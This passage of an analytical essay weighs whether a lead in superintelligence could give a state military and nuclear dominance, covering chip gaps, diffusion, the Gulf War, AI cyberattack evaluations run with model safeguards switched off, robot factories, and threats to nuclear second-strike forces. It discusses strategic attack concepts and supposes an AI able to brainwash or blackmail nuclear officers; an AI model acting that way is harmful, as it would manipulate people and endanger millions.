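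But a stolen model doesn't come with chips to run it on. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their AIs are equally capable. If China stole the latest American model and both sides continued at those speeds, the Americans would regain a three-month lead in little more than three months. To keep the lead at zero, China would have to steal repeatedly, or take the research methods as well as the weights. A single theft could still ruin a plan that depended on no other state having the capability.

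People also carry knowledge that companies rarely publish, such as which experiments failed. China trains close to half of the world's best AI researchers, according to Segal. Many of them work in the United States, which Wang attributes to higher pay, more computing power and talented colleagues. For now, this flow probably helps the leader more than the follower. It could reverse if Washington made Chinese researchers unwelcome, or if Beijing offered them enough chips.

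Falling costs spread capabilities even to countries and groups that do no frontier research. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate covers the cost of using AI, not of training a new frontier model. The leader benefits from the same savings, but if a capability has a fixed threshold, such as being able to break into a particular kind of system, a rival doesn't have to match the leader's latest model. It only has to wait until last year's level of performance becomes affordable. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier.

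### What keeps a leader ahead

Chips are the hardest of these advantages to copy. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit its most important ways of expanding. China's abundant electricity has not made up for this gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and found that one of the country's largest AI sites had about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American one. They project that the site will remain far behind until at least 2028.

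Export controls work only if governments enforce them. RAND describes American officials taking months to act on warnings while chips suited to running AI kept reaching China. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, Washington and the American laboratories moved simultaneously against China's use of smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented just outside China, and the outputs of American models. Parekh illustrates the effect as an American lead that grows from between three and six months to nine months. It is too early to test this, but if Chinese models fall further behind during 2027, that would suggest that access to American chips and models had kept the lead shorter.

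The policy may not last long enough for such a test. In December Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared strict enforcement with a transactional approach of bargaining with Beijing over chips, and judged a path between the two more likely than either. Anthropic argues that America mostly needs to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. The company would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but the figures from Epoch AI support its view that the chip advantage is large.

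Greater spending reinforces the lead in chips. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed laboratories may be able to train their models directly on user feedback, which developers who give their models away never see. Revenue from those users also pays for the next model.

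A laboratory that hides its best model protects it from distillation but loses the revenue and feedback that releasing it would bring. A government could replace the revenue with public money. It would have more trouble replacing the feedback, although an AI that mainly does AI research might need less of it.

The public gap has not been growing quickly, though it should be if the American advantage in chips makes research 1.9 times as fast. At that pace, a leader that starts three months ahead would be nearly 14 months ahead after a year if nothing leaked. Either Chinese companies have been making up the difference by copying, or the advantage in speed is smaller than Parrack thinks or has only just begun to appear. Parrack expects chips to matter more as AI does more of the research, so the past two years may be a poor guide to the next two.

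### Inventing a technology and using it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters most. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, that many industries can use. These technologies took decades to raise productivity. He argues that the countries that gained most had spread them widely through their economies, whether or not they had invented them.

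Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and mechanised production through American industry, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan did so well in electronics that many Americans expected it to overtake them. But the United States put computers to use across more of its economy, and Japan fell behind. Ding and Allan Dafoe make a related argument about armed forces in *Engines of Power*, using electricity to show how slowly and broadly a general-purpose technology changes military strength.

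If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model matters little compared with decades of adoption. Wide use could itself still give a state a decisive and lasting economic advantage. China's AI Plus policy fits Ding's theory better than a race to superintelligence does.

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, argued in January 2026 that the competition has no single finish line. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* partly supports this, finding that scarce resources and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress. One country could then lead in the most capable models while another led in cheap models or factory robots, without either having won.

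This is a convincing description of 2026, but as a forecast it assumes that winning one of these races wouldn't decide the others. Someone who expects superintelligence would say that a country that had it could soon design better robots and cheaper models too. Ding's history has the same weakness. It took decades to train enough engineers and rebuild enough factories for electricity, but AI could supply much of its own skilled labour. His evidence also comes from only a few industrial revolutions, so it can't show how a much faster one would go.

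### Whether an intelligence explosion could outrun diffusion

Proponents of the dominance claim can accept that AI leads are short today but argue that an intelligence explosion would change that. Segal considers this possible. He writes that the middle powers would never catch up if advanced models could rapidly improve themselves and development still needed colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital. By middle powers he means countries such as India and Japan, which have a small fraction of the leaders' computing power, while China is much closer to the leaders.

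Most ways to catch up would work less well in an intelligence explosion. A follower might need three months to collect the leader's outputs, train on them and release a model. That delay is tolerable when AI advances slowly, but if the leader's methods changed every few weeks, the follower would be copying something obsolete. The leader might also stop releasing models, so that rivals had no outputs to train on. It might forbid its researchers to leave or publish.

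A rival could still catch up through theft, since a more valuable file takes no longer to copy. A rival with enough chips could also make the same discoveries independently and start its own intelligence explosion a few months later. On the evidence so far, faster progress hasn't lengthened the public lead, measured in time. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days behind one of Anthropic's models, although Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace by METR's estimate. However, public scores would not show a growing lead inside the laboratories.

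An intelligence explosion would also have to shorten the time it takes to turn AI into superiority. It could greatly speed up research and design, but it would do less for steps that depend on factories, materials and physical tests, at least until robots had rebuilt the factories. By then, a rival a few months behind would probably have the same AI. A purely software attack would avoid most of these delays, so it is the route to superiority most likely to be completed within a lead as short as today's.

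## Whether superintelligence would win conventional and cyber conflicts

How soon a state could use a lead in AI to win a war depends on how much superintelligence would shorten each stage between inventing a weapon and fighting well with it. These stages differ for physical weapons and cyberweapons, so the timing may differ too.

### From an invention to an army

Invention and design consist mostly of thinking, so superintelligence would shorten them most. Hendrycks and colleagues class designing military drones as a "tame" problem, one with clear limits and a clear test of success. They class securing supply chains and reorganising armed forces around AI as "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and tend to produce new difficulties with every attempted solution. So even these writers, who think AI could produce superweapons, expect much of the difficulty to come after design.

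Testing is harder to speed up. Simulation can replace many trials where engineers understand the physics well, as they do for the shape of a wing. It predicts less reliably how a sensor will perform in smoke and mud, or what an enemy will do after seeing the weapon once. Production depends on machine tools, explosives, chips and the people or robots who assemble the weapons. An AI could plan a better factory, but people or robots would still have to build it.

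AI differs most from earlier technologies in training and doctrine (an armed force's agreed way of fighting). The crew of a new tank needs months of practice, whereas a skill learned by one autonomous drone can be sent to all the others in a software update. The people who command, repair and supply the drones can't change so quickly. Horowitz argued in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a country's capacity to adopt a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far the organisation has to change. This applies to the country leading in AI as well as to those behind it. Generals who don't trust their AI's plans will gain little from them, and a rival with a more adaptable army could get more out of a slightly older AI.

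The table gives an invented example of a weapon that takes ten years from first idea to use in the field.

| Stage | Today | If AI does the thinking instantly | If robots also build and operate the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention and design | 3 years | None | None |
| Testing | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Production | 3 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| Training and doctrine | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
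| Total | 10 years | 4 years | 2 years |

Here instant design makes the whole programme only two and a half times as fast, and robots make it five times as fast. Aschenbrenner's century of military progress in less than a decade would need a speed-up of more than ten times. A leader might get closer to that by skipping generations of weapons. If design takes no time, it can spend its four years building a weapon that engineers would otherwise have reached only after three or four earlier models. But engineers normally learn from each model what breaks in the field, and a leader that skipped three would have to rely on its simulations instead.

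The first military benefit of an AI lead would probably come from making a country's existing weapons work better, which would not require new factories. Better software could help drones recognise targets and missiles resist jamming, and better planning could get fuel and spare parts to the right place. The size of the benefit would depend on how many weapons the country already had.

### The Gulf War comparison

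Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence that a technological lead can be decisive is the 1991 Gulf War. In Situational Awareness, he points out that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, so an attacker would normally have needed three to five times as many troops. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000. He credits guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors and tank sights, all technologies the Iraqis could have understood. Based on these figures, he expects a few years' lead in superintelligence to be just as decisive.

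In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) agrees that the result was extraordinary. He counts 240 dead among 795,000 coalition troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. But he denies that technology alone explains it. He also finds that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis overall, though not in many of the important battles, whereas Aschenbrenner says it barely matched them.

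The US Marines are a difficult case for Aschenbrenner's argument. Their tanks were mainly M60A1s from the 1960s, which lacked the thermal sights, modern armour and modern guns of the Army's M1A1s. The Marines attacked head-on, and some of the Iraqi heavy divisions they met fought back, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. Biddle also cites the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert. American units with M1A1s have fought hundreds of mock battles there against a resident force that plays an enemy with T-72s, the best Iraqi tank, and the resident force almost always wins.

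Biddle's explanation is that new technology let skilled attackers punish mistakes far more severely than before, and that the Iraqis made many. Even the elite Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were the only visible features in the flat desert, and American shells went straight through them. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn of the ground attack, so many crews mistook the first explosions for another air raid and ran to their shelters.

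Biddle tested this explanation with computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment wiped out a Republican Guard brigade. The simulations changed one or more conditions at a time.

| Conditions in the simulated battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Both Iraqi mistakes, full US technology and skill | 2 |
| Iraqis have warning but stay behind sand piles | About 2 |
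| Iraqis dig in properly but have no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and have warning | Almost 50 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, no US thermal sights | 16 |
| Iraqis have warning but stay behind sand piles, no US thermal sights | 39 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, no US thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, full US technology, but a straggling US formation | More than 25 |

With both Iraqi mistakes corrected, the Americans lose more than 70 per cent of their vehicles despite their technology. But technology also matters a great deal. Without thermal sights and air supremacy, the Americans lose 40 vehicles even when the Iraqis make the same mistakes they made in reality. Against an attacker with the best equipment, either mistake alone is disastrous for the defender, so better technology leaves a defender less room for error.

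The simulation covers a single desert battle, and Biddle chose which mistakes to correct. Other military scholars disputed his account in the same journal the following year. Biddle later extended it into a general theory in his book *Military Power*, which holds, according to Ashbrook's *Transformation*, that how armies use their forces matters more than technology or numbers. Chinese officers drew a conclusion closer to Aschenbrenner's. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) finds that their documents mention troop quality but treat the war mainly as proof of a technological revolution that demanded joint operations.

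Biddle's explanation weakens the Gulf War comparison more than it weakens the case for superintelligence, because a superintelligence would bring skill as well as weapons. It could notice an enemy's mistakes within seconds and coordinate thousands of units to exploit them. Against a country with no advanced AI, the result might well resemble 1991. The result would be different against a rival whose AI was three months behind, because the Iraqi mistakes were elementary, and any competent adviser, human or AI, would have told Iraqi forces to dig in and post better lookouts.

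However, Biddle's claim that good soldiers can withstand better weapons is based on late twentieth-century weapons, and what counts as a mistake depends on what the attacker can exploit. Thermal sights made it fatal to rely on a pile of sand, which had previously been only a poor defence. A superintelligence might find fatal flaws in positions that every human officer would approve, and its sensors might find tanks that a 1991 army could have hidden.

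The comparison also omits the step from inventing weapons to having them. The coalition's advantage was in equipment it had already built and practised with for years. A lead in AI begins as a lead in ideas, and becomes comparable only once the weapons have gone through the stages in the earlier table.

### Wonder weapons

A state with one invention powerful enough to decide a war would have less need for general superiority. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, lists such "wonder weapons" as the first of its five problems. Its example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't retaliate in kind. Mitre and Predd think governments should prepare for a wonder weapon, but they don't predict that anyone will build one.

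Weisiger (2025), a political scientist, wrote *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* for Perry World House. He accepts that AGI would bring real military advantages but thinks it is easy to overstate what the first country to have it would gain.

Weisiger argues, partly from game theory, that a defender facing a cleverer opponent can protect itself by being unpredictable. If there are two roads into a country and the defender guards one at random, even a perfect intelligence will choose the unguarded road only half the time. His historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had realised sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. He argues that an AGI might have identified this plan as the best gamble available, but that the plan could still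 have failed.

The argument from unpredictability is sound, but unpredictability limits the value of cleverness more than the value of strength. Suppose the attacker always wins on the unguarded road and wins 80 per cent of the time on the guarded one. It then wins 90 per cent of its battles without outguessing the defender. An attacker with good enough sensors could also see which road was guarded, and the defender's random choice would no longer help.

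Weisiger also argues that opponents adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming systems and simple nets. Any weapon that gives one side a great advantage becomes the other side's most important target, and there is so much firepower on the battlefield that hardly anything survives there for long. An army that relied on AI would need a constant supply of replacements, and the rate of supply would limit what it could do.

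Weisiger doesn't estimate how long countermeasures would take. This is the main weakness in his case, because proponents claim that the leader would win before anyone could respond. Nets and decoys are quick to make, but a defence against an unfamiliar kind of weapon might take a year to invent and build. A rival would also be better off if it had adopted ordinary military AI early. Weisiger expects many of the benefits of machine speed to arrive well before AGI, which would leave the first country to build AGI with a smaller advantage over other modern armies. He also expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack.

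### What AI can do in cyber conflict

Cyberweapons require no factories, and copying them costs almost nothing. AI can do most of the work of inventing, testing and using them. If superintelligence could defeat a major power within a few months, it would most likely do so through cyberattacks.

AI's hacking ability has improved very quickly. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken human experts an estimated 20 hours.

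AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

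The result also shows how much a lead of about four months in model releases can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt to get into this network, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November, succeeded every time. The gap between the two models might have looked much smaller on a benchmark that awards partial marks.

The test conditions favoured the attacker, however. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's own reservations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to detect and respond to an intrusion. It was smaller and simpler than most real networks, and one standard protection was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended. 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题*,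 adds that the test can't show whether the models would escape detection in a real network, stay hidden there or do any damage. On the other hand, AISI regards the result as a lower bound, because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might improve it.

Active defenders can make a large difference. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes exercises in which the American cybersecurity agency CISA attacked a water utility and a government organisation, with their agreement, and got into both. The utility quickly detected the attackers and shut them out, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. A country at war would be watching closely, but it would also need to respond to the alerts it received.

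Harder targets have also held out. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested the model's ability to attack real software and hardware. The model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. Important military systems may resemble the targets in that category more than they resemble an ordinary company's network.

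### What attackers have done with it so far

Attacks outside the laboratory have been less impressive. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited no new weaknesses. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The tools were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might not last.

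A week later, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two assessments are compatible. Many of the attackers in November were using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models, with software designed by security testers. They did not need original research while so many organisations left known weaknesses open. Their methods show what is profitable for criminals with ordinary tools, but are little guide to what a state could do with the best model in the world against a particular enemy.

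AI also helps defenders. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC chief executive Richard Horne says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of weaknesses in a single update and that AI lets them find and fix flaws faster than ever. Each fix closes a way in for every attacker, including the state with the best AI. But a fix works only once people install it, and armed forces often run old equipment that they can't easily take out of service. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough.

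The leader's advantage depends partly on how fast these abilities grow. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of cyber task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's previous estimate was eight months. At the faster rate, a lead of six months, roughly the gap between the best Chinese open-weight models and the best closed ones, means that the leader's AI can complete tasks

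2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4

times as long. That is a substantial advantage, though the follower reaches the same level half a year later. The NCSC expects open-weight models to have abilities like those of GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027.

### From breaking in to disabling a country

Getting into a network is much easier than disabling a country's armed forces. An attacker would have to reach many different systems, stay hidden in all of them and strike them all at about the same time, because the first failure would alert the defenders of the rest. The victim would then start repairs, so the attacker would have to keep the victim's forces out of action or follow up with conventional forces before they recovered.

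Weisiger points out that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to use every cyberweapon it had. He also argues that an AGI could not reliably get into systems that aren't connected to outside networks. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, did damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems were cut off from the internet. But it was a carefully prepared attack on one plant, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

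A superintelligence could prepare thousands of attacks of that quality at once, so Russia's failure in Ukraine is weak evidence about what it could do. Human experts were scarce, and each operation took much of their time. Disconnecting systems, keeping spare equipment and practising without computers would still help a defender, even one less intelligent than the attacker. But the defender must take these precautions before the attack, and they slow its forces even if no attack comes.

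The evidence from 2026 makes it reasonable to expect that a leader could break into many of a rival's networks, but it doesn't show that the leader could disable the rival's armed forces long enough to win a war.

### Drones and interceptors from automated factories

Robot factories would weaken Weisiger's point about supply. If robots could build weapons and more robots, a country could replace its losses without finding more workers. An army with the billions of drones that Aschenbrenner imagines could lose many of them to a well-prepared defence and keep attacking until the defenders ran out of ammunition.

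The first country to have superintelligence might not have the most factories. Aschenbrenner himself writes that China is better than the United States at building things, and that in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. A follower might start automating its factories three months after the leader but have twice as many to begin with, and output might then double equally fast in both countries.

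| Time for output to double | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.6 |
| 3 months | 1 |
| 1 month | 4 |

Under these assumptions, a three-month head start in AI makes up for the leader's smaller industrial base only if output doubles more than once every three months. A longer head start or better weapons would make this easier, but a follower that had been building drones for years would start with a larger stockpile.

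To support his case for interceptors, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies shot down 99 per cent of what he describes as about 300 missiles. More than half were slow drones, and the defenders had hours of warning. More got through in October 2024, when Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles. Firing several interceptors at each missile could still stop many more of them. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, and the chances are independent, one interceptor per missile lets 30 per cent through, while four let through less than 1 per cent. The chances aren't fully independent, though, because interceptors often rely on the same radars and software, and a decoy that fools one may fool them all.

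Mass production also helps defenders. If two countries can both build cheap drones in huge numbers, either would find it very dangerous to move an army or a fleet towards the other, and the likely result is a stalemate. A country has a far greater advantage if only it can mass-produce them. Automated production would therefore increase a leader's power most over countries without advanced industry, and much less over a large industrial rival a few months behind.

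### Winning battles and dominating a rival

A complete battlefield victory can leave the loser's government in place. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years after the defeat that Aschenbrenner describes. The coalition had gone to war to free Kuwait and stopped once it had. This is typical of limited wars, in which a country fights for a particular goal and uses only part of its strength. The outcome depends heavily on the losses each side will accept, and people defending their own country will often accept more.

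Weisiger argues that the United States did not lack military capacity when it failed to impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq. He also does not expect superhuman propaganda to solve this problem. He doubts that any message could make soldiers or citizens act against their most important interests, and thinks people who suspected foreign AI propaganda might resist more fiercely.

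Superintelligence could still change these limits. A government that sent robots in place of soldiers would lose few of its own people, so voters might tolerate a long occupation. Robots could also watch streets and guard buildings without getting tired or being rotated home. Afghanistan is therefore a less reliable guide to what a leader with cheap robot soldiers would be willing to attempt.

Subnuclear dominance would probably be uneven. A country that had it might defeat non-nuclear states quickly, keep rival ships out of disputed waters, or win a war over a third country, but it would find it much harder to dictate to another nuclear power. In an essay in Perry World House's collection, the political scientist James Fearon contends that even huge conventional and economic advantages from AGI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed peer. A cyberattack that destroyed such a country's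 infrastructure would also be dangerous, because its leaders might see it as a threat to the state's survival and respond with the nuclear weapons that still worked.

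## Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

Superintelligence could bring a strategic monopoly, and not just subnuclear dominance, only if it could stop a nuclear rival from retaliating. A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities doesn't simply have to take orders, even if it has badly lost the conventional war.

In his essay for Perry World House, James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. North Korea has a minuscule economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's. Before 1945, a state like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, and American pressure has not stopped its weapons programme. Its conventional missiles also protect it, since they can reach Seoul.

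Fearon compares a war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and governments usually care most about their own survival. The state that leads in AI might well outbid a weaker rival on lesser matters. Goldstein and Salib, writing for LawAI in 2025, can imagine a country with AGI winning any conventional war, but they don't think it would rule the world if nuclear deterrence held.

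### What an attacker would have to defeat

A second-strike capability requires weapons that survive the first strike, someone able to order their use, and a way to get them to their targets. An attacker could try to eliminate any of these. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could help an attacker succeed. They expect deterrence to survive gradual progress in AI, but say very fast progress could change their conclusion.

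Nuclear powers protect their weapons in different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China have these too, along with missiles carried on large trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone. A varied arsenal is harder to destroy, because an attacker has to solve several unrelated problems and use all the solutions within minutes of one another.

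### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but the ocean distorts sound. Commercial shipping is also making the sea noisier while submarines get quieter. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they are so hard to detect. An attacker might have to search tens of millions of square miles. By his figure, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

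AI could help find submarines by combining many faint signals, such as sonar, the disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and wakes that satellites might pick up by radar. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine that was found. Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that AI could make a search on this scale affordable by the mid-2030s. He imagines large constellations of radar satellites, and other satellites that use pulses of light to detect submarines up to 200 metres down. He thinks such projects are physically possible but have so far been too expensive.

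Better technology might overcome some of the obstacles. Underwater drones have poor endurance today, for example, but a state with robot factories might build millions of better ones. The defender can create other obstacles by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, sabotaging sensors near its coast and keeping its boats in waters it patrols. Fearon relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy navies can't follow, though a lake would be a much smaller area to search from space.

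Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. But submarine fleets have temporarily become more vulnerable in the past. Between the 1960s and 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The US never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. Still, the Soviets were slow to adapt, and the technological gap was small compared with the one proponents of the dominance claim expect.

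### Mobile launchers and silos

Searching for trucks on land suits AI better. Intelligence agencies collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are pictures for training an AI to recognise them. The AI wouldn't have to find each truck's exact position. If it narrowed the search area enough, the attacker could bombard all of it with nuclear warheads.

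Lalwani points out that the defender can respond with very simple measures, such as nets over roads or decoy trucks. These make every sighting less certain and don't require an AI as good as the attacker's. Older habits such as moving at night or under cloud would help less. They hide a truck from ordinary cameras, but Pimpale's radar satellites would work in the dark and in any weather. In a war, the defender might shoot at the satellites to create gaps in their coverage.

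The best-known argument that deterrence is eroding predates today's AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that countries have protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening and hiding them, but that more accurate weapons have made hardening less useful and better remote sensing has made hiding more difficult. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the article in the same journal, in an exchange titled *New Era or New Error?* (2019).

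More accurate missiles threaten silos most because silos can't move. Accuracy also allows an attacker to use smaller warheads that produce little fallout. Drawing on Lieber and Press, Pimpale suggests that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken one of the moral restraints on a leader. But a country that sees missiles coming can launch its silo-based missiles before they are hit, a policy called launch on warning. To prevent this, an attacker would have to strike very quickly or confuse the warning system. Pimpale notes that a missile from a nearby submarine could travel 2,000 km in about ten minutes, so the defender might have very little time to decide whether to launch.

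Lieber and Press make a strong case that arsenals need more protection than they used to. The trend they describe threatens small arsenals much sooner than large, varied ones, and it would have to continue much further before an attacker could count on destroying every weapon.

### Command systems

Cyberattacks on nuclear command are the most plausible way for AI to matter, and the part of the problem Winter-Levy finds hardest to assess. AI has recently succeeded against well-defended test networks, so it would be unwise to dismiss such attacks. American nuclear command depends on more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars and aircraft that serve as command posts. Some are already vulnerable, but AI poses little threat to others, such as bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon.

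Blocking a rival's orders for an hour would leave all its missiles intact, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered. But the delay could help the attacker. *Superintelligence vs the second strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a strike on a country's leadership and command centres that delays its decisions for minutes or hours. The attacker could use that time to hunt for the remaining weapons, and would no longer have to hit everything at once.

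Some countries have prepared to retaliate without their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an instruction to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership was gone.

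Disconnecting command systems from outside networks would protect them further, but people still have to operate them. Fearon admits he doesn't know what a country could do about an AI able to brainwash or blackmail the officers who operate them or the country's leaders. He adds that nuclear deterrence might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. This is fair, but his case for deterrence therefore depends on AI being unable to manipulate people that well.

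### Missile defence

With a perfect missile shield, a state could attack without first finding the enemy's nuclear weapons. The shield would have less than 30 minutes to track potentially hundreds of missiles flying at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish the warheads from the decoys and hit the warheads. AI could improve tracking and sorting, but it would have to learn partly from the enemy's missile tests, which the enemy could alter to mislead it. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

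Pimpale thinks AI could change this by making interceptors cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a country can defeat a defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defence would have the financial advantage. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale's general forecast is only about tenfold, which would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile.

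Even a tenfold reduction in costs looks difficult on Pimpale's figures. Research, development and administration account for roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending at the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI made all of this free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The remaining costs are mostly for making and launching rockets. AI could reduce some of these too, because they include office work and parts that are expensive mainly because of testing. Robot factories could reduce the remaining costs much further. Pimpale's forecast doesn't assume progress in robotics, but an industrial explosion after superintelligence would include it.

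A missile shield also wouldn't stop bombs delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon thinks worry about American missile defence contributed to the project. He suggests that a government that no longer trusted its missiles might hide small nuclear devices in an enemy's country in advance. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Smuggling nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous, since the discovery of one could start the war the government was trying to prevent.

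### The odds of destroying everything

Small chances of failure add up quickly when an attacker has to destroy every weapon. As an illustration, suppose that a country has ten missile submarines and that an attacker has a 0.95 probability of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

or 60 per cent. If the probability for each boat is 0.99, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. The attacker would still have a one in ten chance of missing at least one submarine, and it would have to deal with the trucks, silos and bombers as well.

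The attacker also has to know these odds before it strikes. The last column of the table shows how many consecutive successful trials the attacker would need to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the probability for each boat is at least as high as stated.

| Probability of destroying each boat | Chance of destroying all ten | Consecutive successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 59 |
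| 0.99 | 90% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 2,995 |

A navy could hold some of these trials against its own submarines. It could also shadow the rival's submarines for months and check its predictions whenever one returned to port. These trials would show much about how well the navy could find submarines, but it couldn't rehearse the attack itself. As Fearon argues, a disarming strike is a single event with thousands of uncertain steps, against an enemy trying to disrupt them. Testing a cyberattack on the real command network would be dangerous because the rival might mistake it for the start of a war. A simulation would be safer, but only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

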